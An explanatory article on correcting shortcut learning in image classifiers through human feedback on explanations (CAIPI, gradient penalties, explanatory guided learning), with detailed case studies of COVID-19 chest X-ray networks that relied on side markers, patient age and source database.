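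If the prediction and explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label and need not comment on the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that the model should not have used. Ordinary active learning cannot handle this last case, which shortcuts typically produce.

Teso and Kersting's version used a method called LIME to generate explanations. They named it CAIPI after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes. LIME removes different parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which parts counted for or against the prediction.

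CAIPI converts the person's marks into new training data. Suppose the model correctly labels a leaf as infected, but the explanation highlights the agar. After the person marks the agar as irrelevant, the program makes several copies of the image with the same leaf and label but different agar, so the agar no longer predicts the label in these copies. If a linear model has to give the same score to two copies that differ only by an amount δ in the agar, then w · δ = 0, where w is the list of the model's weights, so the weight on the agar must be zero. In practice the copies only push the model towards this result, because training requires the right label, not exactly equal scores.

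The program can fill the marked part with random values, with an alternative value, or with the same part of another training example from the same class. Copying from the same class would work poorly if every example of that class contains the cue, because the copy would contain it too.

Teso and Kersting tested the idea on a version of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Each picture had a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A simple network scored 48% on the test pictures without correction, 82% with one counterexample for every training picture, and 85% with three. Because the method changes only the data, it works with any kind of model.

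### A penalty on the wrong reasons

Schramowski and colleagues corrected the leaf network by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. They adapted a formula from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*:

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The second sum penalises wrong reasons. The feedback mask A is 1 where the person has marked input j of image n as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and the derivative measures how much the sum of the model's log probabilities over the classes changes with that input. The third sum discourages large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two penalties.

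Take a single image of an infected leaf with two inputs, spots on the leaf and a tint in the agar, both with a value of 1. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score s, and the probability of infection is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An "agar model" has a weight of 1 for the spots and 2 for the agar. A "spot model" has weights of 3 and 0. Both have a score of 3 and therefore the same probability, 0.953. The mask marks the agar. With two classes, the derivative for the agar works out as its weight times (1 − 2p), which is 2 × (−0.905) = −1.81 for the agar model. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.0001, the loss is:

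| | Agar model | Spot model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers: −log p | 0.0486 | 0.0486 |
| Wrong reasons: λ₁ × derivative² | 0.01 × 3.28 = 0.0328 | 0 |
| Large weights: λ₂ × sum of squares | 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0005 | 0.0001 × 9 = 0.0009 |
| **Total** | **0.0819** | **0.0495** |

Without the penalty in the middle row, the agar model would have a slightly lower loss than the other model (0.0491 against 0.0495), so training would favour it. The penalty reverses that order. If the mask were empty, the penalty would be zero for both models and training would be the same as ordinary training.

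For the leaves, Schramowski and colleagues weighted the classes because there were few healthy samples. They also took the derivative with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, so that the penalty acted on the quantities used to compute the Grad-CAM heatmaps.

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data. This works badly here because the held-out data contains the same shortcut, so checking accuracy on it would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about equally large. For the leaves, the researchers chose λ₁ by looking at the resulting heatmaps.

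Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with the same kind of grey squares as the clothing pictures. Their network scored 55% on test images with random squares, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested without squares. Training with masks that marked the squares raised its score to 96%. They also built small coloured images that could be classified equally well by two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 masks, or 50 if every training batch included some of the masked images.

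### Six methods and imperfect feedback

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of using feedback. RRR is the loss of Ross and colleagues, and RRR-G is its Grad-CAM version. RBR applies a penalty through influence functions, which trace predictions back to training examples. CDEP penalises a different kind of explanation, contextual decomposition. HINT rewards the model when its heatmap matches the part it should use, and CE adds counterexamples as CAIPI does.

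On Decoy-MNIST, an uncorrected network scored 78.9%. The researchers then supplied correct masks, masks that covered only the top half of each square, and arbitrary masks over an empty strip of the image that contained neither the square nor the digit. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Correct mask | Half of the mask | Arbitrary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
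| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| CE | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

All six methods worked with correct masks. An arbitrary mask contains no useful information, so it should leave accuracy unchanged. With CDEP it helped almost as much as a correct mask, so CDEP's success on this test cannot be credited to the feedback. With RBR it greatly reduced accuracy. Incomplete feedback was noticeably worse than correct feedback for RRR-G and CE, although Friedrich and colleagues describe it as nearly as good. CE does worse because each counterexample it adds still contains half of the square. On clothing pictures, half a mask raised CE's accuracy by only 3.4 points, compared with 29.4 for a full one.

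Masks take time to draw, so the researchers also varied how many they used. RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, and CE needed considerably more. In another test, they trained a network normally for 50 rounds and then switched on the correction, as a developer would after discovering a shortcut. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR.

The results were less clear on real skin images from the ISIC 2019 collection, some of which show coloured patches next to the lesion. When Friedrich and colleagues removed images with patches from the test set, the uncorrected network scored 88.4%, and none of the six methods improved on that. Grad-CAM highlighted 35% of the patch area in the uncorrected network and 1% after correction with RRR-G. But RRR-G trains against Grad-CAM heatmaps, so they are a poor test of it. With LIME, the highlighted area fell only from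 64% to 35% after the RRR-G correction. The leaf study has the same weakness where the researchers judged the correction by the kind of heatmap they had penalised, so their tests with replaced backgrounds are better evidence.

After the researchers penalised the patches, the heatmap for one skin image was bright on the dark corners of the picture, a possible shortcut they had not known about. They did not test this with an intervention, and they left the skin images out of their remaining experiments partly because of it. A Frankfurt project on COVID-19 X-rays used the same loop and also went from one confounder to the next.

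### Photographs of men and women

A more recent test combined counterexamples with the gradient penalty. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, trained a network to label people in everyday photographs as male or female, a task in which models often rely on the surroundings. In each round, a program selected five photographs and treated everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. CAIPI distorted the colours of the background in one, three or five copies of each photograph. The hybrid method made these copies and also applied the penalty. The table gives some of the results, with all heatmaps from Grad-CAM:

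| Method | Accuracy | Overlap of heatmap and person (0 to 1) | Share of heatmap on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.6% | 0.32 | 74% |
| CAIPI, most accurate version | 75.4% | 0.34 | 70% |
| CAIPI, version with most overlap | 66.1% | 0.50 | 58% |
| Gradient penalty, better version | 71.1% | 0.33 | 67% |
| Hybrid, best version | 73.3% | 0.49 | 51% |

The hybrid moved the heatmaps onto the person and lowered accuracy by about one point. CAIPI alone could do nearly as well on the heatmaps, but it lowered accuracy by eight points. In another version, CAIPI raised accuracy slightly, classifying about two more of the 257 test photographs correctly.

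Satriani and colleagues also report that errors became more evenly divided between the sexes. Women accounted for 53.8% of the errors before correction and 52.0% in the CAIPI version with the most overlap. But this is hard to call an improvement in fairness, because errors rose for both sexes, and more for men. By the reported percentages, the number of misclassified women rose from about 35 to about 45, and the number of misclassified men from about 30 to about 42. The outlines also included people's clothes, so the feedback could not discourage a network from relying on clothing.

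### What the loop can discover

In all these benchmarks, the feedback came from a program that already knew where the cue was, so the benchmarks measure how well a method corrects a known shortcut. An unknown shortcut can be found only if the loop presents an example that contains the cue and the person recognises from the explanation that something is wrong.

The usual way of choosing examples, which is to pick those the model is uncertain about, makes the first of these unlikely. A model that relies on a printed letter will be confident about films with the letter, so this method will tend to select films without it. Satriani and colleagues compared this method with selecting photographs that the model had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. Selecting the confident ones led to more overlap between heatmap and person in every setting they tried, but with CAIPI alone it gave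 lower accuracy.

The cue was fairly easy to recognise in the leaf images, because the agar lay outside the leaf and a biologist knew it was irrelevant to the diagnosis. If the network had instead used a change in leaf colour caused by the greenhouse, for example, the shortcut would have been harder to spot, because the heatmap would have highlighted the leaf, as expected. CAIPI also misses a chance to correct the explanation when a shortcut produces a wrong answer, because it then asks only for the right label.

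Schramowski and colleagues studied how people react to wrong explanations. They told 106 people recruited online that a picture of nine black or white squares was positive if both top corners were white. Each participant then watched a model classify 30 pictures as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. One group saw no explanations. For a second group, red dots explaining the model's answers ended up on the two top corners, and for a third group the dots ended up on the wrong squares. At the end, the third group trusted the model significantly less than either of the others, although the model had given all three groups the same answers. Correct explanations did not raise trust significantly compared with no explanations. In an earlier version of the study by Teso and Kersting with 17 students, 35% believed that the model had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations, 65% when the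 explanations were correct and 12% when they were wrong.

These participants knew the right rule in advance, so the studies show that people care when a model's reasons are wrong, but not that they would notice a wrong reason they didn't expect. The participants also didn't correct the model themselves, and correcting it may have a separate effect on trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who gave more interactive feedback to an object detector judged it more negatively. Other studies had found the opposite, mostly on tasks where the right answer was a matter of opinion.

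### When the model's questions flatter it

A person who sees only the examples that the model selects may also trust it too much. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this narrative bias in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*. They illustrate it with 941 blue points and 100 red points, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a grid. A model trained on only a few of the red clusters predicts blue with high confidence everywhere else. It therefore selects points at the edges of those few clusters for the person to label, and in time it classifies and explains those points well. The person sees these good results and never learns about the missing clusters. In the follow-up paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), the model was still selecting points around the same few clusters after 140 queries.

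Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, lets the person choose the examples. After each round of training, a program fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions and turns it into a list of rules, usually 5 to 30. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged about 39 to 48 with a raised liver enzyme. A doctor who thinks the rule is wrong can supply the record of a patient who contradicts it, and the model retrains with that record included.

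In simulations on the red and blue points, this method reached an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for a model that asked about its most uncertain points. The simulated person was unusually capable, picking the worst rule about 90% of the time, but the method still worked when the simulated person was less attentive. On 15 ordinary datasets without planted blind spots, it did about as well as the alternatives, and on a German credit dataset it did slightly worse.

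Popordanoska and colleagues measured narrative bias as the model's score on the examples the person sees minus its score on the test data. On the red and blue points, it was +0.34 when the person was asked about points the model was uncertain about and −0.69 with guided learning. The negative figure is almost inevitable, since the person deliberately picks mistakes and the model scores close to zero on them. It means the examples no longer make the model look better than it is, but the person may still end up with an inaccurate idea of its quality.

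Reading a full list of rules takes more effort than checking one explanation, and the list only approximates the model. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using it occasionally, between ordinary rounds. The rules also need inputs that people can name, such as age or an enzyme level. A rule about individual pixels would mean little to a biologist, and a rule could include the agar's properties only if someone had thought to record them.

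Ross and colleagues had proposed a search that doesn't require people to name inputs or supply masks. They train a network, automatically mask the inputs with the largest gradients in each image, and train another network with a penalty on those inputs. Repeating this produces a series of networks that use different evidence, and an expert can compare their explanations. On Decoy-MNIST, the second network already ignored the grey squares and matched the accuracy of one trained without them. However, the search cannot distinguish a shortcut from a good reason and will penalise either. By the last round, some of the networks had started using the squares again.

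## Frankfurt's COVID-19 X-ray project, where one fix led to the next confounder

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frankfurt project in which computer scientists, information systems researchers, radiologists and lung specialists tried to build a network that recognises COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Several of them had worked on the leaf study, and they used the same penalty for wrong reasons. In the leaf study, a plant physiologist made one decision that covered every image, whereas the Frankfurt team ran the same kind of loop four times, with hospital doctors inspecting the results.

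The paper is mainly about how to organise machine-learning projects, with the X-rays as its worked example. After each round of training and inspection, the team discusses the results with the doctors and then starts another loop, delivers the network, or abandons the plan and rethinks it. The paper gives one set of scores per loop, with no margins of error.

The team started from the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues had assembled from public collections and pictures in published articles (*Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?*, 2020). The database won an award on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, and many research groups used it. Its creators reported 97.9% accuracy at sorting the X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and viral pneumonia (pneumonia caused by other viruses).

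The Frankfurt team downloaded its copy in March 2020. They retrained AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that had already learned from ImageNet photographs. For the first loop, they put a random half of the X-rays in the training set and divided the rest evenly between validation and testing. The four loops differed as follows:

| Loop | X-rays | Penalty outside the body | Heatmaps | Test accuracy |
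|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1,341 normal, 1,345 viral pneumonia, 219 COVID-19 | No | Grad-CAM, VarGrad | 91.06% |
| **2** | Same as loop 1 | Yes | VarGrad | 94.50% |
| **3a** | 1,341 normal, 1,345 viral pneumonia | Yes | VarGrad | 93.91% |
| **3b** | 594 normal and 512 pneumonia from a new source, same 219 COVID-19 | No | VarGrad | 67.23% |

### Loop 1: the letter R

The first network looked very good, since always answering "viral pneumonia" would have scored only 46%. Pfeuffer and colleagues say that projects too often end at this point.

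The team then looked at Grad-CAM heatmaps. The published heatmap, for an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, showed that the network relied heavily on a letter R in the upper left corner. Radiographers use this letter to mark the patient's right side, but not every X-ray in the database had one. Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might appear more often on X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Newer machines may add the letter more often, or a region with many cases may have used machines that print it automatically. COVID-19 patients also often lie face down to help collapsed parts of the lung reopen, and this position makes it practical to put the marker on the detector.

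The researchers did not test these ideas, report how many X-rays in each class had the letter, or erase the letter to see whether the network's prediction changed. A group in Seattle did test such markers by swapping them. Still, people without medical training can see that a printed letter is not a sign of disease.

### Loop 2: body outlines and highlighted shoulders

To deal with the letter and similar marks, the team made an instruction video and hired crowdworkers to outline the body on nearly 3,000 X-rays. On the doctors' advice, the crowdworkers marked the torso, lungs and throat. The feedback masks covered everything outside these regions, and the researchers retrained the network with the penalty. Accuracy rose to 94.50%.

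Three computer scientists, three information systems researchers and four doctors then met online to inspect the new heatmaps. The heatmaps came from VarGrad, which gives finer detail than Grad-CAM. VarGrad adds random noise to an image many times and measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies. The team coloured important pixels red where the original X-ray was bright and blue where it was dark.

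Each class had its own pattern. Normal X-rays had blue areas between the ribs, viral pneumonia had many red areas, and COVID-19 had a cloud of blue and sometimes reddish dots in the lungs. Even the non-experts could see these patterns, and the team found them promising.

Some heatmaps also highlighted the area around the shoulders, and only the doctors wondered why. They looked closer and saw that the highlighted areas matched parts of the skeleton that change as a child grows. In a young child, for instance, the rounded end of the upper arm bone has not yet fused with the shaft.

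This led the team to check the database. All the normal and viral pneumonia X-rays were of children, while the COVID-19 X-rays were mostly of adults. The network could therefore recognise COVID-19 largely by telling adults from children.

The body outlines could not remove this confounder. They may have included the shoulders, in which case the penalty did not apply there. Age also affects much more of an X-ray than the shoulders. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, point out that children's rib cages differ visibly in size from adults', and that such networks can learn size. Unlike a letter in the corner, a patient's age cannot be masked without also covering the lungs.

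### Where the extra accuracy came from

The accuracy for each class shows how the score could rise while the age confounder remained. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Class | Test images | Correct in loop 1 | Correct in loop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal (children)** | 336 | 98% (about 329) | 99% (about 332) |
| **Viral pneumonia (children)** | 337 | 83% (about 281) | 91% (about 307) |
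| **COVID-19 (mostly adults)** | 54 | 96% (52) | 89% (48) |
| **All** | 727 | 91.06% (662) | 94.50% (687) |

The whole gain came from the children's X-rays, which made up 93% of the test set. The network got slightly worse on COVID-19. Losing the letter R as a useful cue could explain this, but a difference of four images could easily be chance.

The published precision, averaged over the three classes, rose from 93.64% in loop 1 to 96.30% in loop 2. Precision is the share of the images assigned to a class that belong to it. There were so few COVID-19 images that a handful of false COVID-19 labels would have lowered the average noticeably. The figures therefore fit only if the network mistook about one of the 673 children's X-rays for COVID-19 in loop 1 and none in loop 2. Nearly all its errors on children were viral pneumonia cases that it called normal, about 55 in loop 1 and 30 in loop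 2.

Both of those classes consist of children, so age cannot help to separate them. The extra accuracy may therefore come from a real improvement, such as greater reliance on the lungs, or from ordinary variation between training runs. Either way, it did not reveal the problem with age, because the test set had the same age gap as the training set.

### Loop 3a: the children's X-rays alone

After finding the age difference, the team tried two remedies. The first was to drop COVID-19, which removed the adults, and train a network to recognise viral pneumonia in children, using the same outlines and penalty. The network classified 98% of the normal X-rays and 90% of the pneumonia X-rays correctly, almost the same as in loop 2. The heatmaps were also similar, with bright parts of the lung counting towards pneumonia.

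This loop raised the concern that X-rays of the same person could be in both the training and test sets, because the database did not identify patients. If a patient had two X-rays in the database and one was in the test set, there was about an even chance that the other was in the training set. The network might then recognise the person's build, or a tube visible on both X-rays, and repeat the diagnosis it had learned.

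The concern also applied to the COVID-19 images in loops 1 and 2. Chowdhury and colleagues list 103 images of only 50 cases from one Spanish hospital among the sources of a later version of the database. The leaf researchers had avoided the problem by keeping all images of a leaf disc in the same set, but the Frankfurt team lacked the information to do this with patients. The concern did not come from the heatmaps, because a bright patch on the lung looks much the same whether the network has recognised a disease or a particular patient's lung.

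### Loop 3b: new comparison images

The second remedy was to keep all three classes and replace the children's X-rays with images from ChestX-ray14, a collection of about 112,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that includes patients of various ages. The team removed side views and images with heavy cropping, poor resolution or prominent foreign objects. On the radiologists' advice, they also removed images that were too dark or too bright. This left 594 X-rays without findings and 512 with pneumonia, which could be viral or bacterial. The 219 COVID-19 images stayed the same.

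Accuracy fell to 67.23% on 293 test images, where always answering "no finding" would have scored 48%. Pfeuffer and colleagues say that telling adults from children is easier than finding the signs of a disease. The loss of the age cue probably explains part of the drop, but the training set was also less than half as large, the pneumonia class was more varied, and the new X-rays had no outlines, so there was no penalty.

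The team then replaced the COVID-19 test images with 243 from Hannover Medical School. The network was even worse at distinguishing COVID-19 from other pneumonia on these images. In both tests, it classified most of the COVID-19 cases it missed as pneumonia rather than "no finding". The team took this as a sign that the network could at least detect illness.

Pfeuffer and colleagues attribute the poor result on the Hannover images to overlap between the training images and the original test images, which would have made the first score too high. Another possible explanation is that the network learned to recognise the source database, since all the COVID-19 training images still came from one database and all the others from the NIH.

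Ben Ahmed and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be. They trained a network on COVID-19 X-rays from Hannover and pneumonia X-rays from the NIH, after cropping each image to the area around the lungs. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the network ranks a random COVID-19 image above a random pneumonia image. It was 1.00 on new images from the same two sources and 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from other sources. When they took both classes from the same regional health system in Spain, the AUC was 0.96 on images from the training sources and 0.63 on images from others.

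The loop 3b heatmaps again often showed clouds of dots in the lungs of COVID-19 patients. The Frankfurt researchers suggest that the dots may mark changes in blood vessels that doctors find hard to see. But loop 3b used the same COVID-19 images as loop 2, so the dots might instead reflect how those images were collected and compressed. One way to check would be to look for the dots on the X-rays from Hannover.

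The team decided to stop and realign the project. For a fourth loop, they planned to collect X-rays with patient information, keep each patient's images in a single set, outline the new training images and try more complex networks.

### Was the network using age from the start?

The database contained the same X-rays in loops 1 and 2, so the age confounder was already there before the fix. People clearly noticed different things after the fix, but the Frankfurt results do not show that the network began using the patient's age once it could no longer use the letter. Researchers have measured such shifts on ImageNet photographs.

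It is less certain whether the first network was already using age. In loop 1 it almost never mistook a child for a COVID-19 patient, as one would expect if it used age. Pfeuffer and colleagues also illustrate the shoulder cue by referring to the loop 1 heatmap that showed the letter R. Unless that reference is a mistake, the network was already responding to the shoulder before the penalty. But the letter, or some other trace of where the images came from, could also have let it separate the classes.

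The network may also have relied on age more heavily after the correction. To find out, the team would have needed to apply the same heatmap method to both networks and compare how much of the relevance fell on the shoulders. The published heatmap from loop 1 used Grad-CAM and those from loop 2 used VarGrad, a finer method that could by itself have made the shoulders easier to notice.

### Were the heatmaps needed?

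Pfeuffer and colleagues present the discovery as a success for explanations, and the heatmaps did prompt the doctors' question. But no comparison group of doctors saw the same X-rays without heatmaps. A radiologist can usually tell a toddler's chest from an adult's at a glance, so a page of ordinary X-rays sorted by class might have prompted the same question.

Other evidence suggests that the heatmaps helped. The doctors had already helped to inspect the results of loop 1, and the paper does not mention anyone raising the patients' ages then. The crowdworkers outlined nearly 3,000 X-rays, more than nine in ten of them of children, though nobody had asked them to look for anything unusual. Seeing the images was apparently not enough to reveal the problem, and a highlighted shoulder gave the doctors something specific to ask about. But with only one project, it is impossible to separate the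 effect of the heatmaps from that of a second look or a longer discussion.

The team also ran no intervention test, such as covering the shoulders. For a broader test, they could have given the loop 2 network X-rays of healthy adults and counted how many it classified as COVID-19. They had suitable images from the NIH by loop 3b. The network very plausibly used age, but the project did not prove it without such a test.

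Reading the documentation would have revealed the age difference without any heatmaps. The normal and viral pneumonia X-rays came from a hospital in Guangzhou, and Hugging Face's *chest xray pneumonia* page gives the patients' ages as one to five. Chowdhury and colleagues named this collection as a source but did not mention that the patients were children, so users of their database would have had to look up the original source.

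Some researchers had done so in 2020. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* lists the Guangzhou collection as paediatric. *Uncertainty-driven ensembles of deep architectures for multiclass classification* states that its comparison images are of children and its COVID-19 images are of adults, but still uses them together.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers on COVID-19 imaging. Sixteen of them used the Guangzhou X-rays for comparison, commonly without mentioning the patients' ages. The reviewers warned that a model trained this way is "merely detecting children vs. adults". They recommended that researchers report the age and sex distributions of their data before evaluating a model, which takes far less work than outlining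 3,000 X-rays. However, such a report only covers properties that someone has recorded, so it would miss a printed letter.

### Training the age cue away

In *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) tried to correct the age cue through explanations, with much less human effort. They used a later version of the same database with a fourth class, lung opacity. By then, viral pneumonia was the only class whose X-rays all came from children. They trained MobileNetV2, a small image network, on 800 X-rays from each class. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps for viral pneumonia often highlighted the shoulder joints.

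Instead of collecting a mask for every X-ray, the researchers picked just two heatmaps by hand. The good example focused on the lungs and chest, and the bad one on irrelevant areas such as the shoulders or the background. During retraining, the program multiplied each X-ray by its heatmap and measured the distance from the result to each example, treated in the same way. The extra penalty for each image was

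max(d(good) − d(bad) + 1, 0).

Here d(good) is the heatmap's distance to the good example and d(bad) is its distance to the bad one. If these are 4 and 6, the sum is −1 and there is no penalty. If they are 5.5 and 6, the penalty is 0.5. Training therefore pushes every heatmap to be closer to the good example than to the bad one by at least 1.

To evaluate the heatmaps, the researchers took the most strongly highlighted 5% of pixels in each one and measured how many lay inside the lungs:

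| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on test images** | 95% | 90% |
| **Highlighted pixels inside the lungs** | 32% | 35% |

This is a small improvement for a loss of five points in accuracy. After the correction, about two thirds of the highlighted pixels were still outside the lungs. The measure does not show how many of them were on the shoulders, the area that caused the concern, but the published examples show heatmaps moving from the shoulders towards the centre of the chest.

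Hagos and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be lower because the original network benefited from the confounding regions, or because the two examples were poorly chosen and made the network worse. Their test could not show which explanation is right, because its X-rays came from the same database, in which every viral pneumonia patient was a child. X-rays of adults with viral pneumonia would have been more informative. The method also compares every X-ray with the same two examples pixel by pixel, so a patient's size and position may affect the penalty.

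The network could get a perfect result on this measure and still be using age, because children's lungs are smaller than adults'. One cannot tell from a heatmap that lies entirely on the lungs whether the network is responding to disease or to size.

### The database since then

The children's X-rays are still in use. *Epanechnikov nonparametric kernel density estimation based feature-learning* (2025) gives the database's current size as 10,192 normal, 3,616 COVID-19, 6,012 lung opacity and 1,345 viral pneumonia images. The copy that the Frankfurt team downloaded in 2020 also had 1,345 viral pneumonia images. The Radiological Society of North America now catalogues a dataset that combines the Guangzhou pneumonia X-rays with normal X-rays from another source. Its entry, *Batch x-ray* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2026), has the keywords "batch effect" and "generalizability".

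In *Accurate Recognition of Pneumonia and COVID-19 by Geometric Shape Normalization*, Ayala-Raggi, Reyes-Cocoletzi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on three of the classes. To remove differences in position, size and orientation, they stretched each pair of lungs to a standard shape, which also cut away most of the surroundings. Accuracy fell from 99.26% on the unaltered X-rays to 98.60%, while only cropping the borders lowered it to 96.24%. They suspect the unaltered X-rays scored highest partly because marks near the edges reveal the class, and they regard that score as invalid.

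Their network confused COVID-19 with viral pneumonia in only 5 of 13,258 cases, compared with 112 confusions between COVID-19 and normal. They call this clinically relevant because the two diseases need different treatment. The age difference between the two patient groups is a simpler explanation for why the network rarely confused them. Stretching the lungs removes differences in their size and outline, but it may leave other signs of age, such as rib development.

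Ayala-Raggi and colleagues also built a mixed dataset in which children made up half of the normal class and half of the pneumonia class. On its test images, the network recognised 99.5% of COVID-19 cases, 93.3% of normal cases and 90.7% of pneumonia cases. All COVID-19 patients were adults because the researchers could not find enough X-rays of children with the disease, so the network could still rule out COVID-19 whenever it recognised a child.

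## Seattle's COVID-19 X-ray audit, where suspected cues were tested by editing images

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) of the University of Washington in Seattle investigated what the many published COVID-19 networks had learned. They edited X-rays to see whether a network's answer would change. The Frankfurt team's heatmaps highlighted a letter R and the patients' shoulders, but that team did not edit any X-rays. The measurements below come from the 2020 preprint of the Seattle audit, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021.

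Other research groups had usually published instructions for building their models, not the trained models, and the same instructions can produce different models. The Seattle team therefore built a representative network and varied it. They audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

### Two datasets, each from two sources

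The team combined four public collections into two datasets:

| | COVID-19 negative | COVID-19 positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset I** | 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, from one US hospital (NIH ChestX-ray14) | 408 X-rays of 262 patients, from journal figures and websites (GitHub-COVID) |
| **Dataset II** | 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in Spain's Valencia region (PadChest) | 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals in the same region (BIMCV-COVID-19+) |

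Dataset I imitates the data behind the published models. All its positive X-rays come from one source and all its negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis have no X-rays, so nobody could compute worst-group accuracy, and a training method that gives extra weight to counterexamples would have none to use. Janizek similarly said, in an account by the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), that methods for reducing weaker associations do not work on a perfect one.

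The researchers expected fewer problems with Dataset II because its two sources cover the same region. However, the sources come from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

The main network was DenseNet-121, a common choice for X-rays, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same data split. Fewer than 2% of the X-rays in either dataset were positive, so a model could exceed 98% accuracy by labelling every X-ray negative. They therefore used the AUC, which measures how well the network ranks positive X-rays above negative ones.

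Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so "half" presumably means half of the margin above 0.5, such as a fall from 1.00 to 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I. Ben Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar fall after training on X-rays from a single Spanish region.

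The team checked several possible causes of the fall in performance besides shortcuts. Two simpler models generalised no better, so the network's size did not explain the fall. The labels might also have meant different things in the two sets of X-rays. Journals tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish patients were labelled positive from a laboratory test, and some may have had clear lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish X-rays so that only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, but the gap remained. This left shortcuts as the best explanation, though the checks could not identify which cues the network used.

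### Heatmaps and generated X-rays

To find the cues, the researchers first made heatmaps with a method called expected gradients, which compares an X-ray with many reference images. The relevance of pixel i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over many random choices of x′ and α. Here f is the model's output, x is the X-ray to explain, x′ is a reference image and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to move from the reference towards the X-ray. The references were COVID-negative training images.

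For a linear model, this average is the pixel's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value in the references. If a model gives a printed letter a weight of 2 and half of the reference films have the letter, the letter's relevance is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 in a film that has it and 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1 in a film that doesn't. Expected gradients can therefore show that a missing letter affected the score, whereas gradient times input would give the missing letter a relevance of zero.

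Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted side markers, such as the letter R, or arrows that appeared only in the images from journals and websites. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the shoulders. On one COVID-positive X-ray, the heatmap highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 there or around the heart. The researchers suspected that these regions reflected how the patient was positioned and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front.

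They then trained a CycleGAN, which has two image generators: G turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and F does the reverse. Two discriminator networks learn to distinguish generated X-rays from real ones, while the generators learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real. Training also penalises the difference between F(G(x)) and x, and between G(F(y)) and y, where x is a negative X-ray and y a positive one. This pushes each generator to alter the given X-ray instead of replacing it with an unrelated one. Each CycleGAN took about a week to train.

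The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness of the image borders.

This method can reveal a wider range of cues because a heatmap covers only what one classifier responded to in one image. If a classifier can rely on the marker, it may make little use of the borders, and its heatmaps will then not show them. The generators, by contrast, have to change anything that a discriminator could use to tell the two groups apart. The altered image also shows how a region changed, whereas a heatmap shows only the region's location. In other projects, physicians have judged generated images of this kind.

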